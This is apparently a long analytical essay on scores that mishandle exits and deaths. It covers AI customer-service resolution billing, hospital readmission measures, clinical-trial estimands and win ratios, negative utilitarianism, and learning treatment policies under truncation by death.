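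Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the customer's frustration and passes them to a person, or if the customer leaves after Fin has asked a clarifying question. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but phoning the company instead doesn't count as returning. If Fin is set to collect information before passing customers to a person, and a customer who asks for a person then goes quiet, Intercom still counts a resolution and charges for it.

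Zendesk, a competitor, introduced a stricter rule in May 2026. If a customer hasn't followed up after 72 hours, a language model evaluates from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk deducts requests that pass, called "verified resolutions", from the client's paid allowance, but not those that fail, called "contained resolutions". This removes the charge for obviously bad answers, but the model can only evaluate what is in the conversation. If an agent gives clear instructions for resetting a password and they don't work, the transcript may look like a success.

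Other companies separate the categories but don't establish what happened to the customer. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, describes "resolved confirmed" and "resolved implied" sessions. When generative AI runs the conversation, a session that times out is "resolved implied" if the agent wasn't waiting for the user to reply. Both types count as resolved in the main chart, but clients can open a panel that shows them separately. Ada reports containment and resolution as separate rates, and its AI agent decides which conversations it resolved.

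Human-staffed services can also leave exits out of their scores. The US tax agency, the IRS, analyzes its live chats without counting customers who quit before reaching an employee, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the agency's watchdog, TIGTA. When TIGTA counted these customers, it found that the IRS had resolved 46% of chats in 2023 and 2024, compared with 58% when they were left out. Both figures are rough, because the same records showed one employee handling 603 chats at once.

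### How many of the silent customers got help?

Intercom's documentation doesn't give the share of assumed resolutions in which the customer's problem was solved. The closest evidence comes from conversations with human employees. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studied customers who wrote a message while waiting and never replied after an employee joined. These customers may have read the employee's answer and left satisfied, or left before it arrived. Across 17 companies, such conversations made up 3% to 70% of the total, with an average of 22%. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company counts these customers as served.

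At one telecommunications company, Castellanos and colleagues trained a model to tell the two groups apart using the messages and their timing. It classified 51.8% of the ambiguous conversations as real abandonments, so counting them all as served would have been wrong for about half of them. The share could be quite different for AI agents. They usually answer at once, so customers are less likely to leave before the answer arrives and more likely to leave because it didn't help.

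*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for AI from a large experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. The experiment compared workers who handled every chat themselves with workers who supervised an AI agent on standard problems. When the AI finished a chat without human help, customers came back about the same issue roughly as often as they did after similar chats with people, but they rated the AI chats 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it was, because human workers took over many of the chats that were going badly, and those chats were not counted among the ones the AI finished alone.

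Of the 680,676 chats in the study, 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. A customer's silence at the end of a chat is therefore weak evidence that the problem is solved. Ratings can't show whether most chats solved the problem either, because only 17% of chats received one.

Counting repeat contacts is better than assuming success, but it has the same weakness as counting readmissions. A customer who gives up and never contacts the company again looks the same in the count as one who got help.

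### Finding out what happened to those who left

Unlike a patient who has died, a customer who leaves a chat still has an outcome the company can check. If the chat was about a password, the company can phone the customer or look at the account to find out whether the password works. Contacting everyone would be expensive, but a random sample is often enough.

Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 chats. In 450 the customer confirms that the problem is solved, in 150 the customer asks for a person, and in 400 the customer gets an answer and leaves without replying. The true resolution rate could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the silent customers got help, to 85%, if all of them did, so counting silence as success gives the highest possible rate.

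Now suppose the company picks 50 of the 400 at random, reaches all of them a week later and finds that the agent solved the problem for 30. That is 60%, which suggests about 240 of the 400. The estimated resolution rate is

(450 + 0.60 × 400) / 1,000 = 69%.

The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × (400/1,000) × √[(1 − 50/400) × 0.60 × 0.40 / 50] = 0.05,

or five percentage points. Fifty phone calls have narrowed the possible range from 45–85% to about 64–74%. Calling 150 customers would halve the margin. The number of chats hardly matters. With 100,000 chats and the same proportions, a sample of 50 would still give a margin of just over five points.

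The tax watchdog has used samples of this size to check the quality of phone calls, though not to trace people who left. Its auditors listened to 200 recorded calls and judged that 52 callers (26%) had received poor service, according to the Journal of Accountancy. From this they estimated that about 1 million of 3.8 million callers had been badly served.

Following up a sample also removes the reward for driving people away. Suppose the company makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 50 customers who would have pressed it instead leave silently with their problems unsolved.

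| Treatment of silent exits | Original agent | Button harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as resolved | 850/1,000 = 85% | 900/1,000 = 90% |
| Leave them out | 450/600 = 75% | 450/550 = 82% |
| Count them as unresolved | 450/1,000 = 45% | 450/1,000 = 45% |
| Estimate from a follow-up | 690/1,000 = 69% | 690/1,000 = 69% |

The last row shows what the follow-up would find on average. After the change, only 240 of 450 silent customers have a solution, so the share of successes in the sample falls from 60% to about 53%, which cancels out the extra exits. Counting every silent customer as unresolved also resists this trick, but it ignores the 240 people the agent did help and would encourage the agent to pester customers for a "thank you".

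At $0.99 per resolution, the client would pay $841.50 for the original 1,000 chats if silence counted as success, but about $683 if it paid only for the estimated 690 resolutions. The client and vendor could agree to adjust each month's bill using a sample of customers, provided someone other than the vendor chose the sample and made the calls.

The method depends on reaching the people in the sample. If only 30 of the 50 answer and 18 of those 30 got help, the rate among those who answered is still 60%, but the rate among the other 20 may be different. Depending on what happened to them, the overall estimate could range from 59% to 75%, before allowing for sampling error.

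Persistently pursuing a small sample is therefore usually better than sending everyone a survey that most will ignore. If the company emailed all 400 silent customers and 17% replied, it would have 68 answers, more than from the phone calls, but it would know nothing about the other 332 customers. If 41 of the 68 said they got help, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 49% to 82%.

The same approach could work for schools, since an exempt pupil can usually still take a test. A state could test a random sample of exempt pupils, with suitable support, and add their estimated results to the school's. Schools would then gain little from exempting pupils who were likely to fail.

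## Choosing an objective that counts the terminal event

A report can list readmissions and deaths separately and let the reader weigh them. But anyone who uses a single number to pay hospitals or train a program has to decide how much a death counts. Any such number sets a weight for death, even if its definition doesn't mention death. Medicare's readmission rate, for example, gives a death after discharge a weight of zero.

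### Five strategies from drug trials

Drug trials face the same choice. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the American text of a guideline that the ICH, an international council of drug regulators and companies, adopted in 2019. Under the guideline, researchers should define the estimand before the trial starts, including how they will treat *intercurrent events*. These are events after the start of treatment, such as death or stopping the drug, that affect what an outcome means or whether it exists. The guideline describes five strategies for handling them. The last column of the table shows what each strategy would reward an *optimiser* for doing. An optimiser is anyone or anything that pursues the score, such as a hospital manager or a learning program.

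| Strategy | What it measures for readmission | What improves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The outcome, whatever else happens to the patient | Undefined if the outcome doesn't exist after death |
| Hypothetical | The share who would return if nobody died | Fewer returns among the living; the effect of deaths depends on the assumptions |
| Composite | Readmission and death combined | Preventing either, at the exchange rate built into the composite |
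| While alive | Readmissions up to the time of death | Preventing readmissions, or leaving less time for them |
| Principal stratum | Readmissions among people who would survive under every treatment compared | Keeping those people out of hospital |

The treatment-policy strategy suits exits after which the person can still be reached. A patient's blood pressure can still be measured after they stop taking a drug, and a customer who abandons a chat can still be asked whether their password works. The FDA text explains that the strategy generally can't handle terminal events, because there is nothing left to measure.

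In the guideline's terms, Medicare's readmission rate is closer to a while-alive measure than a treatment-policy measure. Patients who die at home stay in the denominator, as they would in a treatment-policy measure, but the rate records whether a readmission happened before death. Under the FDA text, researchers who use a while-alive strategy should also report how long patients in each group lived and take particular care when deaths differ between treatments, but the readmission penalty uses only the rate.

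Dividing by time doesn't solve the problem. Hypothetical regimes A and B have the same readmission hazard, but B has a higher death rate. Both produce 0.8 readmissions per 100 event-free days (days alive before any readmission), so an optimiser scored on this rate isn't penalised for B's extra deaths.

The hypothetical strategy works well when the imagined scenario could really occur. For example, researchers may want to know how a drug would perform without a rescue medicine, which is unavailable in some places. But a scenario in which patients can't die could never occur. Records also can't show how many of the patients who died would have returned, so whoever chooses the assumptions has a good deal of control over the score. This weakness is worse in a payment formula than in a research paper, where sensitivity analyses can make it tolerable.

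The principal-stratum strategy restricts the question to always-survivors, people who would live under either regime. The question is sensible, but by definition it excludes B's 95 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Nobody can identify the always-survivors either, because each patient experiences only one regime. The patients who actually survived can't stand in for them, because more of the frailest patients died under B.

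The remaining option is the composite strategy, and death is perhaps its clearest use in the FDA text. According to the guideline, an average among survivors only is an inappropriate summary of the effect of a treatment that saves lives.

Statisticians still disagree about when the definition needs to include death. EIWG's list of queries about the guideline, *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), reports no consensus on whether to select intercurrent events by how often they are expected or by how much they matter clinically. Expected frequency is a poor criterion for a score that someone will optimise, because deaths may be rare when the designer writes the score but become more common once people respond to it.

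### Ranking three regimes

Regime B is an easy case because it triples the death rate for almost no benefit. Regime C is harder. It halves A's daily hazard of readmission, to 0.4%, but raises the daily hazard of death by a quarter, to 0.25%. Per 1,000 patients, C has 98 fewer readmissions than A and 16 more deaths. For simplicity, suppose that every readmission lasts five days and that nobody returns twice or dies after returning.

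| Objective over 30 days | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 20.7% | 19.6% | 10.9% | C |
| Readmitted if nobody died, assuming independence | 21.3% | 21.3% | 11.3% | C |
| Readmissions per 100 event-free days | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | C |
| Readmitted or died | 25.9% | 34.3% | 17.7% | C |
| Mean event-free days | 25.9 | 24.5 | 27.3 | C |
| Days alive and out of hospital, keeping days before death | 28.22 | 26.73 | 28.44 | C |
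| Days alive and out of hospital, scoring a death as 0 | 27.48 | 24.68 | 27.45 | A |
| Readmissions plus 10 × deaths, per 100 patients | 72.6 | 166.6 | 79.0 | A |
| Fewest readmissions with deaths at or below 6% | 20.7% | over limit | over limit | A |

B beats A only in the first row. Any objective that charges a reasonable price for a death puts A ahead of B, and "reasonable" covers nearly everything. Let a readmission cost 1 and a death cost *w*. Then B wins only if

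19.6 + 14.7*w* < 20.7 + 5.2*w*,

which, before rounding, requires *w* to be below about 0.12. Someone who prefers B must think that one readmission is worse than eight deaths.

For A and C the break-even weight is about 6. People could disagree about that in good faith, because some readmissions are frightening and disabling and others are a night on a drip. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) says that weighted outcomes have been held back in medicine by the difficulty of agreeing on weights and the complexity of the analysis. But a designer who calculates the break-even value first can often avoid choosing an exact weight. The disagreement is irrelevant if the break-even value is 0.12, and even at 6 the designer at least knows that people only have to agree on whether the weight is above or below 6.

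Each of the other objectives also implies a value of *w*, the weight of a death relative to a readmission. "Readmitted or died" sets *w* at 1. When days before death count, a death under regime A loses about 16 days on average and a readmission just under five, so *w* is a little over 3. Scoring every death as 0 raises the loss from a death to 30 days and *w* to about 6.5, just enough to put A ahead of C.

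### When the milder event dominates

Counting readmission and death together is useful because an outcome that includes both fatal and non-fatal events avoids the problem of competing risks, as the 2023 review *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management* describes. The review also gives three conditions for a valid composite, proposed by Montori and colleagues in 2005. The components should matter about equally to patients, happen about equally often, and respond similarly to treatment. Readmission and death don't meet the first condition, because death matters far more to patients.

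In the example, a regime that halved A's hazard of readmission and tripled its hazard of death would tie with A at 25.9%, because 104 fewer readmissions per 1,000 patients would offset 104 more deaths. The two regimes would also tie on mean event-free days. That measure accounts for when events happen, but it stops counting a patient's days at readmission just as it does at death.

In real trials, the more common event can account for almost all of the difference in a combined outcome. EMPEROR-Preserved tested the drug empagliflozin in about 6,000 patients with heart failure, and its main outcome was a first hospitalisation for heart failure or a cardiovascular death. Pocock and colleagues report that 415 patients on the drug and 511 on placebo had one of these events, and hospitalisations account for 93 of the 96 fewer events on the drug. There were also 25 fewer cardiovascular deaths on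 the drug, but only three of the 25 show up in the main outcome. The rest of the difference arose among patients who had already been hospitalised, and the analysis counted only each patient's first event. It therefore left out 148 cardiovascular deaths across both groups, almost a third of the total.

In that trial, deaths and hospitalisations changed in the same direction. But in CLEAR, a trial of the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid, the positive result came from fewer heart attacks and fewer procedures to reopen arteries, while slightly more patients on the drug died of cardiovascular causes. This seems to be the usual pattern. According to *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, a 2024 article, earlier research found that the less important outcomes drive most composites, and that death often has the lowest event rate and the smallest treatment effect.

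A composite can also understate a treatment's benefit on the gravest outcome it includes. Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026), in *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, compared 38 composites from eight kidney-disease trials with the gravest outcome in each, either kidney failure or cardiovascular death. They divided the logarithm of the composite's hazard ratio by the logarithm of the gravest outcome's, so a value of 1 means the two agree. The composite mostly understated the treatment's effect on the gravest outcome when that outcome made up less than a quarter of the events, and mostly matched it when the share was between half and three-quarters. The number of components made no detectable difference. Most of the individual estimates were imprecise, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one of them.

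A score that stops at each patient's first event misses deaths that follow a readmission. Counting every death in the period easily fixes this, but only a weight can account for the difference in importance between a death and a readmission.

### Counting days alive and out of hospital

Researchers in intensive care increasingly count the days a patient spends alive and out of hospital. This measure works where Medicare's excess-days measure failed, when a patient dies at home on day ten instead of returning to hospital for five days. Over a 30-day period, the death lowers the count from 25 days to 10.

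The details of scoring matter, and many researchers don't report them. *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 trials and trial plans. In 32 of them a patient who died scored 0, in three −1, and in 16 the number of days the patient had spent out of hospital before dying. One gave patients who died +1, which would rank them above a survivor who never left hospital. Another 57 specified no rule, including four that planned to use hospital-free days as their main outcome. Reporting is better in surgical research, but still not good. *Days at home after surgery as a perioperative outcome*, a 2024 review, found that 18 of 78 articles didn't report how they handled death.

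Each rule rewards different outcomes. If patients who die keep the days at home they had already accumulated, as in the 2026 trial protocol *Prophylactic Olanzapine Versus Placebo in Comatose Survivors of Out‐of‐Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a day dead counts the same as a day in hospital. Hastening a death cannot raise the score, since a dead patient earns no more days at home, but a patient who dies on the first day scores the same as one who spends the whole month in hospital and then recovers. The 2026 trial *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* scored deaths as −1 so that an early death could not look better than a long hospital stay.

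Scoring any death as 0 or −1 brings back the deadline problem from heart transplants. Suppose a patient spends ten days at home, returns to hospital and is dying there on day 25. If the patient dies that day, the score is 0. If doctors keep the patient alive until day 31, it is 10. If the score still counts the days at home before a death, it is 10 either way and the hospital has no reason to delay. Shackleton and colleagues suggest using 0 pending more work with patients, and want researchers to report mortality alongside the total. That is reasonable for a trial whose doctors aren't paid by the result. For a payment scheme, counting those days and adding a separate penalty for each death seems safer, because the designer can make the penalty as large as needed while still counting the days at home. The penalty still creates a small deadline at day 30, but a longer period would soften it,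 as would a penalty that shrinks gradually the longer the patient survives.

Medicare has used a measure of this kind, called Days at Home. Yale CORE's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP) Meetings* (2021) reports that outside experts broadly liked an early version for patients with complex chronic illness. One concern was that neglectful care could score higher, and one member asked how the measure would deal with mortality in such a sick population. National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3667* describes a version adjusted for patients' risk of death, and its *Comment Brief* (2022) lists the measure as "Not Recommended". CMS's *PY 2025 Quality Measurement Methodology Report* (2024) nevertheless includes it for every year from 2021 to 2026 for groups of providers who look after high-need patients, and the quality scores affect what those groups are paid.

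### Ranking outcomes instead of weighting them

The *win ratio*, introduced in 2012, is meant to rank death above other outcomes without assigning it a numerical weight. Researchers compare every patient on one treatment with every patient on the other. In each pair, whoever lived longer during the time both were under observation wins. If neither died, whoever stayed out of hospital longer wins, and if neither went to hospital, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is one treatment's wins divided by its losses.

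The win ratio counts deaths that a first-event analysis misses. In PARTNER, a trial of replacing heart valves through a catheter in patients too ill for surgery, Pocock and colleagues count 61 deaths after a rehospitalisation. With these included, the win ratio was 1.87 in favour of the new valve. They recommend also reporting the *win difference*, the percentage of pairs won minus the percentage lost, because the ratio ignores ties. EMPEROR-Preserved had a win ratio of 1.25, but three-quarters of pairs were tied and the win difference was only 1.9 points.

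Death comes first within each pair, but a win on a minor outcome adds as much to the total as a win on death. Suppose we rank patients in the three regimes by the worst thing that happened to them in the month, ignoring dates. A patient under B beats a patient under A in 18.0% of pairs and loses in 28.5%, a win ratio of 0.63, so A is rightly ahead. But C has a win ratio of 1.51 against A, despite its extra deaths, because most pairs contain no death and are decided by readmissions.

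This problem gets worse as the list of outcomes gets longer. DAPA-MI tested dapagliflozin in 4,017 patients after a heart attack. When deaths and heart-failure admissions were rarer than expected, the investigators adopted a list of seven outcomes that began with death and ended with losing at least 5% of body weight. The win ratio was a highly significant 1.34, but weight loss contributed by far the most to it. For the original outcome of cardiovascular death or heart-failure hospitalisation, the hazard ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.40. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the analysis captured a meaningful benefit.

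Win ratios can also be circular, with treatment X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, which makes them awkward as an objective. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026) give an example in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*. On X, 60% of patients live two years and 40% live five. On Y, 30% live one year and 70% live four. On Z, everyone lives three.

- X beats Y in 58% of pairs.
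- Y beats Z in 70%.
- Z beats X in 60%.

No treatment is best, and more data won't change that, because the circle is a property of the distributions themselves. An optimiser that switched to any treatment that beat its current one would never stop switching. Average survival does rank the three, at 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0 years. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes also prove that circles can't occur under certain conditions, such as when every group's outcomes are normally distributed, so the problem may be rare in practice. They worked with complete follow-up. With uneven follow-up, even the quantity being estimated becomes unclear, as *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics* acknowledges of its own trial.

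The win ratio is useful for testing whether a drug does anything. As a target to maximise, it is a poor choice.

### A separate limit on deaths

Another way to avoid a weight is to keep minimising readmissions but cap deaths at, say, 6% of patients. In the table, this rules out both B and C. The cap is easy to explain, and once deaths reach it, no reduction in readmissions can justify another death.

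When a limit on deaths is set well above the current death rate, an objective that only minimizes readmissions allows deaths to rise to the limit for even a small reduction in readmissions. Suppose the limit is 10% and a hospital can choose the regime for each patient. It gets the fewest readmissions by putting about half the patients on B, which raises the death rate from 5.2% to 10%. Per 1,000 patients, that means 48 more deaths and about six fewer readmissions, and the hospital's score improves.

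A tight limit has the opposite problem, because a hospital can exceed it by chance. A hospital with 100 patients, all on regime A, would see more than six deaths about a quarter of the time even if it did nothing wrong. Risk adjustment doesn't remove this noise, but larger samples or judging the hospital over several years would reduce it. A limit therefore works best as a backstop to a score that already penalizes each death, because it can then be high enough to catch disasters without punishing bad luck.

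### Deaths that patients accept

All of these repairs treat a death as a failure, and sometimes it isn't one. Suppose a dying patient wants to stay at home, and the score gives a penalty of 10 points for a death and 1 for a readmission. The hospital loses 10 points if it respects the patient's wishes, but only 1 if it readmits the patient and prolongs life past day 30. A designer who raises *w*, the weight on death, to protect patients from neglect also strengthens the incentive to override wishes like this one.

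Leaving all hospice patients out of the score would let a hospital improve its results by steering people who are likely to die into hospice. The exclusion is safer if it covers only patients who had chosen hospice before the index stay began, since nothing the hospital does afterwards can change who they are. For everyone else, someone independent could ask a sample of patients and bereaved families whether staff had offered a choice and followed it. One member of Yale CORE's panel wanted the measure to capture the fact that some patients do not prefer care at home. A count of days or deaths can't do this, because two patients with identical records may have wanted opposite things.

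### When nobody is left

If regime B's death rate is high enough, readmissions almost vanish. At a death hazard of 80% a day, only 1% of patients would ever return. The same problem arises in ethics. Karl Popper had proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". *Negative Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1958) describes a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that some people will certainly experience if they go on living, so anyone whose only aim is to minimise suffering has a duty to use it. Death is the terminal event here, and killing everyone best meets the objective because it prevents all further suffering, which is the target event.

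Popper had two other principles, roughly "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny", and killing everyone presumably violates both. Smart replies that these principles are justified by the suffering that tyranny causes in the long run, which can't happen if everyone is dead. If the principles don't depend on that justification, they conflict with the duty to minimise suffering, and someone who takes that duty seriously should override them. Similarly, a limit on deaths has to be justified by the deaths themselves being bad. If it exists only because deaths usually go with bad care and more readmissions, it has no justification when deaths reduce readmissions.

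Critics often use Smart's case to argue for ordinary utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarianism has a parallel problem. It implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone, even if they were living in a paradise, and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Defenders can answer that such an opportunity will never arise, or that good people should cultivate a character that wouldn't consider it, but a negative utilitarian can give the same answers. Knutsson concludes that such cases give no reason to prefer either theory.

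This is persuasive as a comparison between the two theories, but it doesn't make Smart's conclusion any easier to accept, and one could take the two arguments together as a reason to reject both theories. Knutsson goes further and finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness, partly because he thinks positive well-being doesn't exist, a view few people share. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts the narrower point. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes a 2022 draft in which he grants that objections with a counterpart against the other theory have "little force" in choosing between the two. He then offers new objections that he believes have no counterpart, which the reply disputes. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) changes what negative utilitarianism minimises from suffering to the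 frustration of needs, including the need for autonomy, so that the theory no longer demands an end to all sentient life.

A mundane version of Knutsson's replacement case can occur in hospitals. Adding a positive term to the objective, such as days alive and out of hospital, stops an optimiser from gaining by removing patients, but it can still gain by replacing them with different people. A hospital that turns away frail patients and admits robust ones will raise its average without helping anyone. The defence is to fix the list of people who count before the optimiser can influence it, for example everyone with heart failure in the hospital's area on 1 January, and to keep them all on the list whatever happens to them.

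## Learning a treatment policy when the dead have no outcome

Suppose a hospital wants to choose the treatment that gives patients the best quality of life after six months. A patient who dies in the second month has no quality of life at six months. Statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*. It differs from missing data because there is no true value to recover. Readmission is different, because a hospital can truthfully record that a patient who died at home did not return. A composite score can assign the dead a value, but many researchers want to know how a treatment affects quality of life itself.

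The obvious approach is to compare the survivors. The table shows what happens to the same 100 patients with and without a treatment that saves some of the frailest.

| Patients who would | Number | Living well if untreated | Living well if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 60 | 42 (70%) | 45 (75%) |
| Survive only if treated | 20 | All dead | 3 (15%) |
| Survive only if untreated | 0 | – | – |
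| Die either way | 20 | All dead | All dead |
| All survivors | | 42 of 60 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

The treatment saves 20 lives and helps three of the other survivors, but the share of survivors living well falls from 70% to 60%. The share falls because the 20 people saved are frail, and most of them are unwell. An algorithm that chose the option with the better average among survivors would treat nobody. A randomised trial would give the same misleading result, because randomisation doesn't make the survivors in the two groups alike.

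### Comparing the same people

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed sorting patients by whether they would survive under each option. The rows of the table are these groups, known as *principal strata*. From top to bottom, they are always-survivors, protected patients, harmed patients and never-survivors. Only always-survivors have a quality of life under both options, so the *survivor average causal effect* is the average difference among them:

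E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1].

Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and S is 1 if the patient survives. In the example, the effect is 75% − 70%, or five percentage points.

Records don't show who belongs to which group, but we can calculate the size of each under two assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated doesn't depend on how they would fare with or without treatment. This holds in a randomised trial. *Monotonicity* means the treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it, so there are no harmed patients. If 60% survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, then 60% are always-survivors and 20% are protected.

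The effect on always-survivors is still uncertain. Everyone who survives untreated is an always-survivor, so 70% of always-survivors live well without treatment. The 80 treated survivors include 60 always-survivors and 20 protected patients. Of these 80, 48 are living well, but the records don't show which group they belong to. If the 48 include all the protected patients, 28 of the 60 always-survivors are living well (47%). If they include none, the figure is 48 of 60 (80%). The effect could therefore be anything from −23 to +10 percentage points, and a larger study would not narrow this range.

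Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, give the general limits for an outcome that is either good or bad:

lower = max{(p₁μ₁ − p₁ + p₀)/p₀, 0}, upper = min{p₁μ₁/p₀, 1},

where p₁ and p₀ are the survival rates with and without treatment, and μ₁ is the share of treated survivors with a good outcome. Calculating the limits separately for patients with different characteristics can narrow them.

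Many researchers get a single number by adding a third assumption, *principal ignorability*, that always-survivors and protected patients with the same recorded characteristics do equally well on average when treated. This is reasonable if the records capture what makes patients frail. If they don't, the assumption brings back the mistake of comparing survivors. With no characteristics recorded, it would put both groups in the example at 60% and give the same effect as that comparison, −10 points.

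### Learning a sequence of treatments

Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, extend this approach to policies that make several decisions as a patient's condition changes. With two decisions, four treatment sequences are possible, and a patient might live or die under each. This makes 16 groups of patients, defined by which sequences they would survive. They look for the policy with the best average outcome among patients who would survive all four sequences.

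Monotonicity simplifies the problem. Anyone who would survive without treatment at either stage would also survive every other sequence, so the chance that a patient is an always-survivor equals the chance of surviving both stages untreated. Researchers can estimate this from untreated patients. With principal ignorability and some standard assumptions about treatment and missing data, the value of a policy π is

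V(π) = E[w(X) × m(X)] / E[w(X)].

X stands for the patient's characteristics at the start, w(X) is the chance of surviving both stages untreated, and m(X) is the average outcome under the policy among similar patients who survive. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving untreated counts three times as much as one with a 30% chance.

To calculate this, Park and colleagues model who gets treated and has complete records, who survives, and how survivors fare. Their estimator starts with the models' predictions and corrects them using the errors on real patients, giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. It is *multiply robust*, meaning that with enough data it gives the right answer even if any one of the three sets of models is wrong, as long as the other two are right. Two mixed combinations also work. The estimator can still give the wrong answer if monotonicity or principal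 ignorability fails.

At each stage, a policy takes a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics and treats the patient if the sum is above zero. A search algorithm looks for the weights that give the policy the highest estimated value.

Park and colleagues tested the estimator on 500 simulated datasets with survival rates of 65% to 70%. With 2,000 patients, its average error was at most 0.22 in five scenarios where it should work and 1.74 in one where it should fail. The random variation in the outcome had a standard deviation of 1.5. The learned policies made the right decisions for 99.2% of always-survivors, compared with 98.7% for a standard method that treats deaths as censoring, so the practical gain was small. In a second set of simulations, the figures were 97.1% and 96.4%. These accuracy figures cover only always-survivors, so they don't show how the policies affected anyone else.

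Park and colleagues' test of the method on real patients is weak. They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, to decide when to put patients with severe sepsis on a ventilator. The outcome was SOFA, a score for organ failure. Of the 1,821 patients, 98.9% survived, so only about 20 died, and 51.6% had incomplete follow-up. The learned policy mostly ventilated older and heavier patients at the first decision and almost nobody at the second. It came closer than the standard method to the best policy on held-out patients, but they used their own estimator to decide which policy was best.

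### Policies that ignore deaths

A policy chosen only for always-survivors can let other patients die without lowering its score. Suppose another treatment saves the same 20 patients but has side effects, so that 65% of always-survivors live well with it and 70% without it. The best policy for always-survivors is then to treat nobody, which keeps three more of them well but lets the 20 patients die.

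One remedy is to require the policy to save at least as many protected patients as a benchmark policy would. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients are older, including 18 of the 20 protected patients but only 18 of the 60 always-survivors. The benchmark treats half of all patients at random.

| Policy | Always-survivors living well | Protected patients saved |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 70.0% | 0 of 20 |
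| Treat a random half (benchmark) | 67.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Treat 56% of older patients only | 69.2% | 10 of 20 |
| Treat all older patients only | 68.5% | 18 of 20 |
| Treat everyone | 65.0% | 20 of 20 |

The third policy is the best one that satisfies the requirement. It saves as many people as the benchmark and does less damage to quality of life, because it treats the patients who are most likely to need treatment to survive. Compared with treating nobody, meeting the requirement lowers always-survivors' quality of life by 0.8 points.

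However, the policy saves only ten people. Treating the remaining older patients would save eight more, and on average fewer than one always-survivor would stop living well. The objective doesn't reward that trade. Similarly, a hospital that only minimises readmissions will let deaths rise to the limit it has been set. If the benchmark is to treat nobody, the requirement has no effect.

Park and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest two other remedies. Doctors could apply the policy only to patients with a high probability, say above 95%, of being always-survivors, or the objective could include a penalty for deaths. Their formula, as printed, adds λ times the death rate to the quantity being maximised, so λ has to be negative to penalise deaths rather than reward them.

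### Learning with a survival constraint

Huang and Jiang build the survival requirement into the method and do not assume principal ignorability. Without that assumption, they can only determine a range for the treatment's effect on always-survivors. The *regret* of a policy is how much worse always-survivors do under it than under the benchmark. The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over that range, among policies that save at least as large a share of protected patients as the benchmark does.

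Before applying the survival requirement, the method treats a type of patient more often than the benchmark does only if treatment would help always-survivors of that type even in the worst case, and less often only if treatment would harm them even in the best case. Otherwise it follows the benchmark. In the first example of this section, the effect was between −23 and +10 points, so the method would follow the benchmark.

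If the resulting policy saves too few protected patients, the method extends treatment to more patients, starting with those for whom it does the least harm to always-survivors per life saved. It calculates this harm by dividing the effect on always-survivors by the share of patients whom treatment saves. In the second example, each life saved means 0.05 fewer always-survivors living well among older patients and 1.05 fewer among younger ones, so the method adds older patients first.

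In simulations, Huang and Jiang used benchmarks that treat every patient with the same probability. The survival requirement made a difference only when this probability was above 58%. The best policy's guaranteed gain for always-survivors was 4.7 percentage points when the benchmark treated 30% of patients, 3.6 at 50% and 2.5 at 70%. (The paper prints these as positive regrets, which would make them losses. The sign is probably a slip, because copying the benchmark gives a regret of zero and the best policy can't do worse than that.) The gain shrank between 30% and 50%, where the requirement had no effect, so the overall decline doesn't measure how much the requirement reduces the gain.

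They also applied the method to ventilation, using data on 1,429 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. These patients had even higher SOFA scores, and 861 of them had been ventilated. An outcome counted as good if the SOFA score had not worsened after 48 hours. The unconstrained policy would ventilate 52 patients for certain, leave 37 unventilated and follow the benchmark for the other 1,340 (94%), for whom the data could not justify any change.

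The survival requirement affected the policy only when the benchmark ventilated more than 40% of patients. At 90%, the policy had to ventilate 192 patients for certain instead of 52. Each of the extra 140 already had a 90% chance of ventilation, so this adds only about 14 ventilations. The estimated guaranteed gain was 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 at 10%, so the requirement seems to reduce the gain only slightly.

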